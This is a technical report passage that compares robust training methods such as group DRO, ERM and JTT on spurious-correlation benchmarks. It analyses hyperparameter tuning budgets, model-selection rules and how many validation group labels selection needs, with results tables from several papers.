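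| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class reweighting | 4.1 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 7.7 |
| JTT | 5.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Class subsampling | 1.4 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| ERM | 5.4 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Group reweighting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Group DRO | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Group subsampling | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

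*Range of the five best configurations, in percentage points.*

Methods that use group labels in training have the smallest ranges on average, while class reweighting, the strongest method that doesn't use them, has the largest. On CivilComments, its five best configurations ranged from 52.6%, well below ERM, to 68.3%. A project that adopts class reweighting to avoid labelling the training set will therefore probably need to spend more effort on tuning.

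These ranges also show roughly how much a shorter search would lower accuracy. The best of 10 configurations drawn at random from the 50 would, on average, rank between fourth and fifth among all 50, so a 10-configuration search would move each method toward the bottom of its range. At the bottom of the ranges, Waterbirds accuracy is 79.4% for ERM and 86.4% for group DRO, a gap of 7.0 points instead of 1.6, and the CelebA gap is 11.3 points instead of 7.2. Trying even fewer configurations would probably widen the gap further, which is consistent with the much larger gaps in the earlier papers.

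The ranges probably understate how quickly scores fall, because the five best runs sometimes include repeats of the same settings. On CelebA, ERM's five best runs all used a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. The grid had only three learning rates, so at least two of those runs must have used identical settings.

Idrissi and colleagues report that learning rate mattered most in their search. For several methods, the five best configurations all used the same learning rate. For group DRO on both image datasets, that rate was 0.00001, the lowest on the grid, so group DRO might have scored higher with a lower rate than any they tried.

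### Equal trials and equal compute

Idrissi and colleagues count four tuned hyperparameters for ERM (learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch), five for group DRO and six for JTT. Group DRO's fifth is presumably the step size for its group weights, but they fixed that at 0.1, ten times the default in the original code. They therefore searched the same 105 combinations for group DRO as for ERM on the image datasets, so giving both methods the same number of trials was fair in that respect. Leaving the step size and the group adjustment out of the search may have been less fair to group DRO.

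JTT has $105 \times 6 \times 3 = 1{,}890$ combinations on each image dataset, and fifty trials cover less than 3% of them. Fifty independent draws from ERM's 105 combinations would include about 40 different ones, or 38% of the total.

The 50 random trials put JTT at a disadvantage only if good settings make up a smaller share of its search space. This is probably the case on text, where half of the repetition factors were outside the developers' range. The number of hyperparameters doesn't matter by itself, because 50 trials always have a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of all combinations ($1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$). Narrowing the ranges for each dataset would help JTT, but it would also use knowledge from earlier tuning that isn't counted in the 50 trials.

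Giving each method equal compute instead of equal trials would change how many configurations each could try. The median time per epoch, averaged over the four datasets, was 39 minutes for both ERM and group DRO, 74 for JTT and 5 for group subsampling. In the time ERM takes to run 50 trials, JTT could complete 26 and group subsampling 390. By the formula for the best of $N$ configurations, having fewer trials would lower JTT's result by about 2 points if its worst-group accuracy varied by 8 points between configurations. Equal compute would therefore weaken the case for JTT further. The comparison between ERM and group DRO would stay the same as long as both train for the same number of epochs.

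Group DRO's five best configurations on Waterbirds stopped after 23 epochs on average, while ERM's five best stopped after 208. If researchers had ended every group DRO run after 60 of the 360 epochs, they could have tried six times as many configurations in the same time and probably lost few of the best models, but they would have needed to know beforehand that group DRO peaks early.

On some other datasets, equal compute would favour ERM instead. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied group DRO to training sets of around 800 to 1,200 images. Each epoch took only slightly longer than with ERM, but ERM usually converged well before 300 epochs and group DRO needed more.

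### Tuning in later comparisons

Equal tuning didn't become standard after 2021. For example, group DRO's 21.8-point lead on Waterbirds in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* is measured against untuned ERM. The paper's conclusions about features don't depend on that gap.

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) describes tuning the ERM-based methods separately from the reweighting methods, among which it counts group DRO and JTT. It mentions early stopping by worst-group validation accuracy only for the reweighting methods. On Waterbirds, the ERM-based methods all used a batch size of 32 and a learning rate and weight decay of 0.0001 each.

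Park and colleagues used a fairer procedure for their baselines. They ran a random search over each method's own hyperparameters, kept the configuration with the highest worst-group accuracy, and trained it three more times with different random seeds. The new runs prevent a lucky seed in the search from inflating the reported score.

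## Equal-budget benchmarks on other data

Three large benchmarks gave every method the same number of random trials. Outside the four standard datasets, their results for group DRO against equally tuned ERM vary widely. Group DRO does slightly worse than ERM when the test images come from a source absent from the training set, but beats it by more than 20 points on datasets with more groups and a stronger spurious correlation.

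### Whole domains as groups

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses a testbed called DomainBed to compare nine methods, including ERM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. Each dataset covers one task and divides its images into domains by source, such as photographs and cartoons. Each experiment trains on all but one domain and measures accuracy on the one left out. Group DRO uses the training domains as its groups.

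In the usual task for group DRO, the test data are some mixture of the training groups. Here the test data come from a hidden domain, which is usually not such a mixture, since no reweighting of photographs and sketches produces a cartoon. The reported score is also the average accuracy on the hidden domain rather than worst-group accuracy.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method 20 random configurations for each hidden domain and chose among them with three selection rules. Training-domain validation holds out 20% of each training domain and keeps the configuration with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out images, much like average-accuracy selection. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. Test-domain validation uses images from the hidden domain, which would not be available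 in a real application. For that rule, they scored only the final checkpoint of each configuration, so it could not be used for early stopping.

| Selection rule | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 65.5 | −1.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8 | 61.8 | −2.0 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 68.4 | −0.5 |

*Accuracy on the hidden domain in percent, averaged over seven datasets.*

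Group DRO trails ERM under every rule, and no other method beats ERM's average by more than one point under any of them. Most of group DRO's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scores 7.5 to 8.0 points below ERM. On the other six datasets, ERM leads by 0.4 and 0.9 points under the two rules that don't use the hidden domain, but group DRO leads by 0.6 points under test-domain validation.

The selection rule changes the scores more than the training method does. ERM's average varies by 5.1 points across the three rules and group DRO's by 6.6. Most of this variation comes from a digit dataset in which the relation between image and label changes from one domain to the next. A paper that selected group DRO by test-domain validation and ERM by training-domain validation would report a 1.4-point advantage for group DRO, although ERM is ahead whenever both use the same rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz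 warn against this kind of comparison and argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

They also repeated the whole study three times with new random configurations, starting weights and data splits. Their standard errors therefore include variation from the hyperparameter search, which the error bars in most other comparisons leave out. On DomainNet, the standard error is about 0.2 points for both methods under training-domain validation, so chance can't explain group DRO's deficit.

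As on Waterbirds, carefully trained ERM did much better than its reputation suggested. On four datasets, it beat the best published result among the methods Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, along with more training data on one of the four. They add that the same techniques might improve competing methods.

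### Twelve datasets with the training groups in the test set

*Change is Hard* presents SubpopBench, which is closer to group DRO's intended use and compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, with over 10,000 models trained. The datasets are the four standard ones, four other image datasets and four medical ones. Each method had 16 random trials per dataset. The best configuration was then rerun with three random seeds, and the reported score is the mean of those runs.

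Each method got the same number of trials, but the search space left out settings that mattered in earlier work. It covered learning rate, batch size, dropout for the text models, and each method's own hyperparameters, such as group DRO's step size $\eta_q$. It did not include weight decay or the group adjustment $C$. For image networks, the lowest learning rate was 0.0001 and the smallest batch size was 64. Idrissi and colleagues' best Waterbirds settings for group DRO and ERM both lie outside these ranges, which may explain why both methods score lower on Waterbirds here, even with all group labels available.

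The benchmark has three settings of label access:

- Group labels exist for both the training and the validation set. For this setting, the benchmark selects models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which gives the best score each method could reach rather than a realistic one.
- Group labels exist only for the validation set, and worst-group validation accuracy selects the model.
- No group labels exist for either set, and worst-class validation accuracy selects the model.

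When the training set has no group labels, methods that need groups use the classes instead. Group DRO then minimizes the loss on the worst class, and resampling balances the classes.

| Dataset | ERM, no labels | Group DRO, no labels | Resampling, no labels | ERM, all labels | Group DRO, all labels | Resampling, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 77.7 |
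| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 62.6 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 63.7 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 72.3 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| NICO++ (60 object classes) | 35.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| Mean | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 73.1 | 72.6 |

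*Test worst-group accuracy in percent. "All labels" means group labels on the training and validation sets, with selection on the test set.*

With all labels, group DRO beats ERM by an average of 8.7 points across these seven datasets, close to the 7.0 points that Idrissi and colleagues found. Both methods use the same selection rule, so the gain comes from training. Adaptive weights explain little of it, since group resampling comes within 0.6 points of group DRO and group reweighting, at 73.9%, is slightly ahead. Group DRO beats every other method on MIMIC-CXR and on MultiNLI, which is again the exception among the standard datasets.

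Group DRO's mean rises by 9.1 points from the setting with no group labels to the one with all of them, but training on those labels may not account for all of that. The selection rule also changes, from worst-class accuracy on validation data to worst-group accuracy on test data. On the same seven datasets, this change alone adds 1.3 points for ERM, 5.0 for CVaR DRO and 7.5 for JTT, none of which use group labels in training. ERM gains little because selecting by worst-class accuracy already finds nearly its best models, whereas JTT depends much more on the rule. These scores don't show whether group DRO depends on the rule as little as ERM or as much as JTT.

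*Change is Hard* reports that when only the validation data has group labels, removing them lowers worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points, averaged over many methods, if models are then selected by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. That loss is much smaller than the roughly 15 points that ERM and group DRO lost in the search by Idrissi and colleagues when models were selected by average accuracy. Group labels on the training set greatly help group DRO and other methods that use them, but make no difference to ERM or JTT.

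### What group DRO adds when it works on classes

With no group labels in the training or validation data, group DRO averages 64.5% over all 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. Class resampling, which only draws each class equally often, averages 64.3%, so group DRO's gain over ERM is weak evidence that its objective helps without group labels.

The gain depends on whether the classes differ in size. In the first row of the table below, the larger class is at least three times the size of the smaller, and in the second row the classes are roughly even. The table leaves out two medical datasets whose published scores appear inconsistent.

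| Datasets | ERM | Group DRO on classes | Class resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with uneven classes | 57.9 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Six with roughly even classes | 59.4 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| All ten | 58.8 | 63.1 | 63.4 |

*Mean test worst-group accuracy in percent, without group labels.*

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 11.5 points on the four datasets with uneven classes and lowers it by half a point on those with even classes. Resampling shows almost the same pattern. The gain therefore comes from correcting class imbalance, which doesn't require adaptive weights or information about a spurious attribute. Most of this average gain comes from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which about nine in ten images belong to the larger class. Worst-group accuracy on CheXpert rises from 41.7% under ERM to 74.7% under group DRO and 74.3% under resampling. On the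 other three datasets with uneven classes, group DRO gains 4.3 points on average.

Class balancing can also help with a spurious attribute when the rarest group belongs to the rarer class. In CelebA, the rarest group is blond men, who belong to the rarer blond class, and worst-group accuracy rises by 10.7 points under group DRO and 16.5 points under resampling.

Most of this improvement seems to need changes only in the network's last layer. One method in the benchmark works like deep feature reweighting but refits the last layer of an ERM network on class-balanced batches. Without group labels, it averages 66.1% over the 12 datasets, more than group DRO. In a separate experiment, *Change is Hard* balanced the data either while training the features or while training the last layer. Balancing for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with mainly spurious correlations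 and by 11.9 on those with mainly class imbalance. Balancing for the features changed both by less than half a point. Balancing for the features mattered more where some attribute values were rare, but it raised accuracy there by only 1.1 points.

### Medical data and the decision threshold

On the medical datasets, a large gain in worst-group accuracy can come from a change in how readily a model predicts the rare class. In MIMICNotes, a small network predicts death in hospital from word frequencies in clinical notes, and the attribute is the patient's gender. CXRMultisite combines X-rays from two hospitals, with 90% of the pneumonia patients coming from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other.

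| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Lowest precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes, ERM | 18.7 | 91.1 | 63.1 | 85.3 |
| MIMICNotes, group DRO | 72.6 | 76.1 | 25.7 | 85.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, ERM | 68.9 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 85.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR, group DRO | 74.4 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 83.7 |
| CXRMultisite, ERM | 0.0 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 93.1 |
| CXRMultisite, group DRO | 19.3 | 84.0 | 12.7 | 79.4 |

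*Scores in percent with group labels on the training and validation sets and selection on the test set.*

On MIMICNotes, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 53.9 points but leaves AUROC almost unchanged. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold that turns scores into predictions. The group DRO and ERM models therefore rank patients about equally well, and the group DRO model mainly predicts death more often. Lowering the ERM model's threshold would probably produce much of the same gain without retraining, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

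The change reduces the lowest precision over the two classes from 63.1% to 25.7%. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. *Change is Hard* finds this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and lowest precision on other datasets too, and warns that it matters in medical diagnosis. Selecting models by worst-group accuracy alone would not reveal this trade-off.

On MIMIC-CXR, whose classes are much more even, group DRO gains 5.5 points in worst-group accuracy and loses 1.3 points in average accuracy. This is better evidence that group labels in training help on medical data. The CXRMultisite result is too unstable to support either method. Group DRO's 19.3% has a reported spread of 13.7 points, and its AUROC is well below ERM's.

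The benchmark's scores are inconsistent for two datasets, MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite. It lists ERM at 80.4% and 50.1% when no group labels are used, but at 18.7% and 0.0% when the model is selected by test accuracy. Selecting on the test set should not lower a score this much, so the no-label table may use a different measure for these two datasets. That measure could be class-balanced accuracy, which is 50.0% for ERM on CXRMultisite.

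### More groups and stronger correlations

Waterbirds and CelebA, with two classes and four groups each, may be too easy a test of group DRO. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared ERM with eight robust methods on these two datasets and three harder image datasets. UrbanCars has two classes and several spurious features. SpuCoAnimals has four classes of birds and dogs with misleading backgrounds. SpuCoSun has four classes of scenes, each with an inserted object that matches the class in 98.5% of the training images.

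They drew 16 random settings per method and kept the three with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They trained each of the three with three random seeds and reported the best average. In total, they trained more than 5,000 models for the comparison.

| Dataset | Groups | ERM | Group balancing | Group DRO | Group DRO minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 5.6 |
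| CelebA | 4 | 78.7 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 10.7 |
| UrbanCars | 8 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 22.1 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 39.0 | 69.9 | 67.1 | 28.1 |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 36.2 |
| Mean | | 56.8 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 20.5 |

*Test worst-group accuracy in percent, with worst-group selection for every method.*

Tuning brings ERM close to group DRO on Waterbirds but not on the three harder datasets. On SpuCoAnimals, the published search grid for ERM has only nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which 16 trials were enough to cover, so too few trials can't explain the gap. A wider search might still have helped, because ERM's best setting combined the highest learning rate with the lowest weight decay in the grid, and the batch size was always 128.

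Comparing group DRO with group balancing isolates the effect of the adaptive weights, because both methods draw equal numbers from each group in every batch. Both also had the same selected learning rate and weight decay on every dataset. Adaptive weights lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points on average. Joshi and colleagues state that group balancing wins on all datasets, but in their results group DRO is 0.8 points ahead on CelebA, which is well within the variation between runs.

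They suggest that constantly changing group weights make training harder when there are many groups. By the end of training on SpuCoSun, group DRO gave very different weights to rare groups of equal size in the same class, so it may have overfitted one rare group instead of learning features that work for all of them. Waterbirds and CelebA have at most one rare group per class, so this problem can't arise there.

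### The new ERM scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

The same benchmark provides an independent check on how well ERM can do on the two standard image datasets. On CelebA, ERM reaches 78.7%, close to the 79.7% from Idrissi and colleagues, and the selected learning rate, weight decay and batch size are identical. This agreement makes the earlier result more credible. It also fits with ERM's lower score of 62.6% in SubpopBench, which came from a search without weight decay.

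The selected ERM model has a low average accuracy on CelebA, 83.4% compared with 91.4% for group DRO. About 85% of the people in the dataset are not blond, so a model that never predicted "blond" would have a higher average than this ERM model. Since its average is 83.4% and its accuracy is at least 78.7% on every group, the ERM model must have labelled between 16% and 20% of the people without blond hair as blond. It came within 11 points of group DRO on the worst group by making many more mistakes on the common groups, a difference that worst-group accuracy alone does not show.

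On Waterbirds, ERM reached 80.1% with a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.0001 and batch size of 128. Sagawa and colleagues had tried the same three values, also with 300 epochs, and the best of their ERM models reached 63.7%. Something other than these settings must account for the 16-point difference, perhaps the code, the pretrained weights or the choice of stopping epoch. The 80.1% score also weakens the case that small batches were the main reason for ERM's improvement on Waterbirds, since it came from a large batch and was within 6 points of the best published score.

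### How much tuning changes the scores

Joshi and colleagues measured sensitivity by dividing the worst-group accuracy of each method's worst setting by that of its best. Averaged over methods, this ratio was at most 30% on every dataset, even though all settings came from recommended ranges. It was lower on the datasets with more groups or classes. Because the ratio compares extremes, one failed training run can make it low, so it is a poor guide to how a typical setting performs. It does show that a researcher who picks one setting from a published range takes a considerable risk.

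An earlier paper had reported poor worst-group accuracy for every method on UrbanCars and concluded that reducing one spurious correlation often strengthens another. With 16 random settings per method, Joshi and colleagues improved on those scores by 23% on average and by up to 37%. A lack of tuning therefore explains part of what had looked like a limit of the methods.

More groups also make selection harder. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over methods, was at most 5 points on the datasets with 4 groups but reached 18 points on SpuCoSun, which has 16. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding one setting that suits many weak groups, although the datasets differ in other ways too. Small validation groups can add to the difficulty. In SpuCoAnimals, each rare group has only 25 validation images, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard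 error of about 9 points.

Methods tuned with the same number of trials can still use very different amounts of compute. Methods that first infer the groups have to train a second model for every setting of the inference step, and Joshi and colleagues estimate that tuning them takes about 100 times as much compute as tuning other methods. They propose checking the inferred groups against the group-labelled validation set, because the accuracy of those groups correlates strongly with the final worst-group accuracy. This would avoid most of the second training runs but still require group labels on the validation data.

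### Larger and more recent pretrained models

Most of these results come from ResNet-50 image networks and BERT, which are small by current standards. The starting network can matter more than the robust method. *Change is Hard* trained ERM on Waterbirds from 11 combinations of architecture and pretraining. When it selected models using group labels, worst-group accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 82.7%. The best model was a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. More pretraining data usually helped, but two vision transformers trained on hundreds of millions or billions of image-text pairs scored lowest.

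The same experiment contains a small test of the selection rule. For 7 of the 11 starting networks, ERM's Waterbirds score was the same under worst-group and worst-class selection, which suggests that both rules picked the same model. For the other 4, the difference ranged from 5.6 points in favour of worst-class selection to 13.9 points in favour of worst-group selection. The experiment also covered JTT and deep feature reweighting, but not group DRO.

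Joshi and colleagues trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. The network had been pretrained with CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. Group DRO's large lead over ERM on these datasets therefore doesn't require changing the network's features.

They then repeated several methods on SpuCoSun with a CLIP vision transformer. Compared with the ResNet results, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 29.3% to 47.8% and group balancing's from 69.9% to 77.7%, so the gap narrowed from 40.6 to 29.9 points. They did not test group DRO with the true groups. The closest substitute is EIIL, which infers groups from an ERM model's errors and then applies group DRO to them. It reached 83.1%, 5.4 points more than group balancing with the true groups. With the ResNet, EIIL had been 4 points behind group balancing, so the ranking of these methods may change again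 with newer networks.

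## How many validation group labels selection needs

Worst-group selection can work with far fewer group labels than the standard validation sets provide. JTT did as well with 119 labelled images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA as with the full validation sets. On Waterbirds, selecting by worst-group accuracy on only 60 labelled images still gave a much better model than selecting by average accuracy. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how many examples of the rarest groups the labelled set contains.

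### JTT with smaller validation sets

Liu and colleagues cut the validation sets of Waterbirds and CelebA to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their size. Each time, they tuned JTT by worst-group accuracy on the remaining images.

| Dataset | Share kept | Images | Images in the smallest group | Standard error | JTT, test worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | all | 1,199 | 133 | 3 | 86.7 |
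| Waterbirds | 1/5 | 240 | 27 | 7 | 84.0 |
| Waterbirds | 1/10 | 119 | 13 | 10 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 1/20 | 60 | 7 | 14 | 76.0 |
| CelebA | all | 19,867 | 170 | 3 | 81.1 |
| CelebA | 1/5 | 3,973 | 34 | 6 | 81.1 |
| CelebA | 1/10 | 1,987 | 17 | 9 | 81.1 |
| CelebA | 1/20 | 993 | 8 | 12 | 82.2 |

*Group sizes are estimates that assume a random cut. Standard errors are in percentage points, for a model with a true accuracy of 85% on the smallest group.*

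Worst-group accuracy drops only on Waterbirds, when the validation set is cut to a twentieth of its size, or 60 images. (The caption in the JTT paper places a drop on CelebA, but the scores show it on Waterbirds.) Even so, 60 group-labelled images are much better than none. Without group labels, selecting by average accuracy on the full validation set gave JTT 62.5% on Waterbirds, a loss of 24.2 points, and the 60 images recover 13.5 of them. On CelebA, 993 labels recover the whole loss of 40.5 points.

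The smaller differences in the table mean little. On Waterbirds, a fifth of the validation images gave a worse model than a tenth, probably by chance. The CelebA scores take only two values, which differ by two test images. Three of the scores are identical, which suggests that the search picked the same model each time. Liu and colleagues report one score per validation set size, so the 76.0% may also be low by chance.

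The statistical model from earlier in the report predicts a more gradual decline. If true worst-group accuracy varies by 8 points between configurations and a researcher tries 16 of them, the expected gain over a typical configuration is 13.2 points with the full Waterbirds set, 9.0 with a tenth of it and 7.1 with a twentieth. The predicted loss at a twentieth is about 6 points, and the observed loss is 10.7. The result of a single selection at that noise level varies by about 7 points around its expected value, so the observed loss is compatible with the model. The lack of any loss on CelebA is also compatible with it, although the noise there is almost as high.

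Very small groups also make the scores coarse. With seven images, measured accuracy moves in steps of about 14 points, so many configurations tie. A model with a true accuracy of 85% classifies all seven correctly about a third of the time, and a model with 75% does so about 13% of the time, so the worse model can easily tie with the better one or beat it.

### Counting rare examples instead of labels

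The figure of 119 images would not apply to most real validation sets. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, so 119 images contain about 13 waterbirds on land. At the training proportions, 119 images would contain one or two on average, with a 25% chance of containing none. A researcher would need to label about 1,100 images to find 13.

Class labels can reduce the number of group labels needed, and every training method here already requires them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest filtering by class before collecting group labels. In CelebA, men make up about 6% of the blond people, but blond men are less than 1% of all images. Labelling 300 blond people would turn up about as many blond men as labelling 2,000 people at random. The other groups are common enough that a few dozen further labels would cover each of them. Oversampling does not bias worst-group accuracy as long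 as the sampling within each group is random, because accuracy is calculated separately for each group.

### Mixing average and worst-group accuracy

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports a similar experiment with five methods. Two are versions of its own method, BR-DRO, which is like CVaR DRO but gives extra weight only to examples that a simple function of the network's features can separate from the rest. One version keeps this function simple with an information bottleneck, and the other with an $\ell_2$ penalty.

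The experiment varied the share $p$ of group labels available for selection. For each value of $p$, the selection score was a weighted mean:

$$S_p = (1-p)\times \text{average accuracy} + p \times \text{worst-group accuracy on the labelled share}.$$

With $p = 0$, this is average-accuracy selection. The last column for each dataset in the table below comes from the paper's main results, which use worst-group selection with all the validation labels.

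| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | All | CelebA, 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.7 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 42.1 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| CVaR DRO | 63.9 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| LfF | 48.6 | 58.9 | 70.3 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 34.0 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 78.3 | 77.4 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 69.3 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 52.4 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
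| BR-DRO, $\ell_2$ | 68.9 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 55.8 | 63.5 | 74.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 |

*Test worst-group accuracy in percent, by share of group labels available for selection.*

With 10% of the labels, every method recovers at least 88% of the difference between having no group labels and having all of them. With 2%, methods recover between 16% (CVaR DRO on Waterbirds) and 67% (JTT on CelebA). Two percent is about 24 images on Waterbirds and 400 on CelebA, including about three from the smallest group in each.

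A larger $p$ provides more labels and also gives worst-group accuracy more weight in the mixed score. A 40-point change in accuracy on CelebA's blond men barely affects average accuracy, but it moves the mixed score by 1.2 points at $p = 0.02$ and by 4.3 points at $p = 0.1$. The improvement between $p = 0.02$ and $p = 0.1$ could therefore come from measuring the worst group more precisely or from giving it more weight.

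The JTT experiment helps separate these explanations because Liu and colleagues gave worst-group accuracy full weight at every size. With 5% of the labels, JTT reached 76.0% on Waterbirds under full weight and 77.3% under the mixed score. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% and 80.5%, respectively. With 10%, full weight was ahead by 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.8 on CelebA. The weight seems to matter little for JTT once it reaches 5%, and the number of labels probably explains most of the later improvement on Waterbirds. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reuses code from the JTT paper, so the two papers' agreement is not fully independent evidence.

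Even a few labels can change which method looks best. Without group labels, the two versions of BR-DRO lead JTT by 6 to 7 points on Waterbirds and 10 to 14 on CelebA. With 10% of the labels, neither version is more than 2 points ahead of JTT on either dataset.

Neither experiment includes ERM or group DRO. The omission matters more for ERM, because people using group DRO also have a group-labelled training set they can use. The lack of results for ERM with 100 group labels is therefore an important gap in the evidence.

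### When overall loss is the safer guide

Zhang and colleagues advise tuning on overall loss when validation data are scarce, based on a simulation with four algorithms and 20 runs per setting.

The simulated task is to predict a number from a position on a line, and the groups are overlapping intervals. Three of the algorithms start with one predictor for everyone. They search for a group on which a separate predictor would do better by a minimum amount, replace the predictions for that group, and repeat. This minimum is the main setting to tune. A low value allows many updates, and a high value stops the algorithm early. The fourth algorithm, Sleeping Expert, combines predictors at random and has a learning rate to tune.

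Zhang and colleagues designed the task so that total loss and worst-group loss would favour different settings. Most observations have values near 4.1, so the first predictor is close to 4 everywhere. No constant comes close to fitting the smallest group's values. Updating a neighbouring group improves the fit between positions 4 and 5 and lowers total loss. It also lowers the predictions between 2 and 3, where the two groups overlap, and this can raise the smallest group's loss. Tuning on total loss therefore favours settings that make this update, while tuning on worst-group loss favours more conservative ones.

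Worst-group tuning worked with 26,000 training points per run but was unreliable with 260, especially for Sleeping Expert, whose predictions are random even after tuning. These are counts of training points, so 260 is not a threshold for validation labels. The predictors also vary more between runs when trained on so little data, which may explain some of the instability.

The image experiments seem to contradict this advice, since selecting by worst-group accuracy on only 60 labelled images beat selecting by average accuracy on Waterbirds. This is probably because average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy there. In the statistical model above, the score from 60 images has a correlation of about 0.5 with true worst-group accuracy, so average accuracy would need a higher correlation to be the better rule. That is unlikely, because JTT loses a lot of worst-group accuracy when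 it is selected by average accuracy. On a task where overall loss follows worst-group loss more closely, selecting on a small labelled set could easily give worse results than selecting on the overall score.

### Spending the labels on training

A researcher with a few hundred group labels can also train on them. Ghosal and Li use them to estimate the groups of the whole training set. They first train a classifier on the labelled validation images to predict the spurious attribute, such as male or female. They apply it to every training image and combine its probabilities with the known class, so that a blond person might count as 80% blond man and 20% blond woman. If $\pi_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, their method, PG-DRO, minimizes

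$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i \pi_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i \pi_{ig}.$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO with the group adjustment.

Nguyen and colleagues use group labels only for the last layer, in a method called classifier retraining on independent splits (CROIS). They train a network by ERM on the training set and choose it by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. They then split the group-labelled validation set in half, using one half to refit the last layer with group DRO and the other to select the final model by worst-group accuracy.

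| Method | Use of the group labels | Waterbirds, all | 10% | 5% | CelebA, all | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | selection | 86.7 | 86.9 | 76.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| CROIS | half refitting, half selection | 90.9 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| PG-DRO | estimating groups, and selection | 91.0 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 89.4 |

*Test worst-group accuracy in percent, by share of the validation group labels used.*

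Both methods that train on the labels beat JTT at every size, and with 5% of the labels their lead on Waterbirds grows to 12 or 13 points. Both papers copy JTT's scores, so the 76.0% is still the result of one experiment. (Nguyen and colleagues also misprint JTT's full-label score on CelebA as 88.1%, which makes their 7.4-point lead look like 0.4.)

On CelebA, PG-DRO scored 89.4% with group labels on 988 images, or 5% of the validation set. Group DRO scored 88.7% with group labels on all 182,637 training and validation images. The 0.7-point difference is within group DRO's reported spread of 1.5 points, so the two did about equally well.

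Training a classifier to estimate an attribute probably takes fewer labels than measuring worst-group accuracy because every labelled image helps. A sample of 988 CelebA images contains roughly 400 men, all of whom help the classifier learn to recognize men, but a worst-group score depends almost entirely on the 8 or so who are blond.

PG-DRO may have used more than 988 group labels in the 5% experiment. Ghosal and Li say that only that share of the validation set has group labels, but they select models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The comparison with group DRO is fair if they selected on the same 988 images, but if they used the whole validation set, PG-DRO used 19,867 labels.

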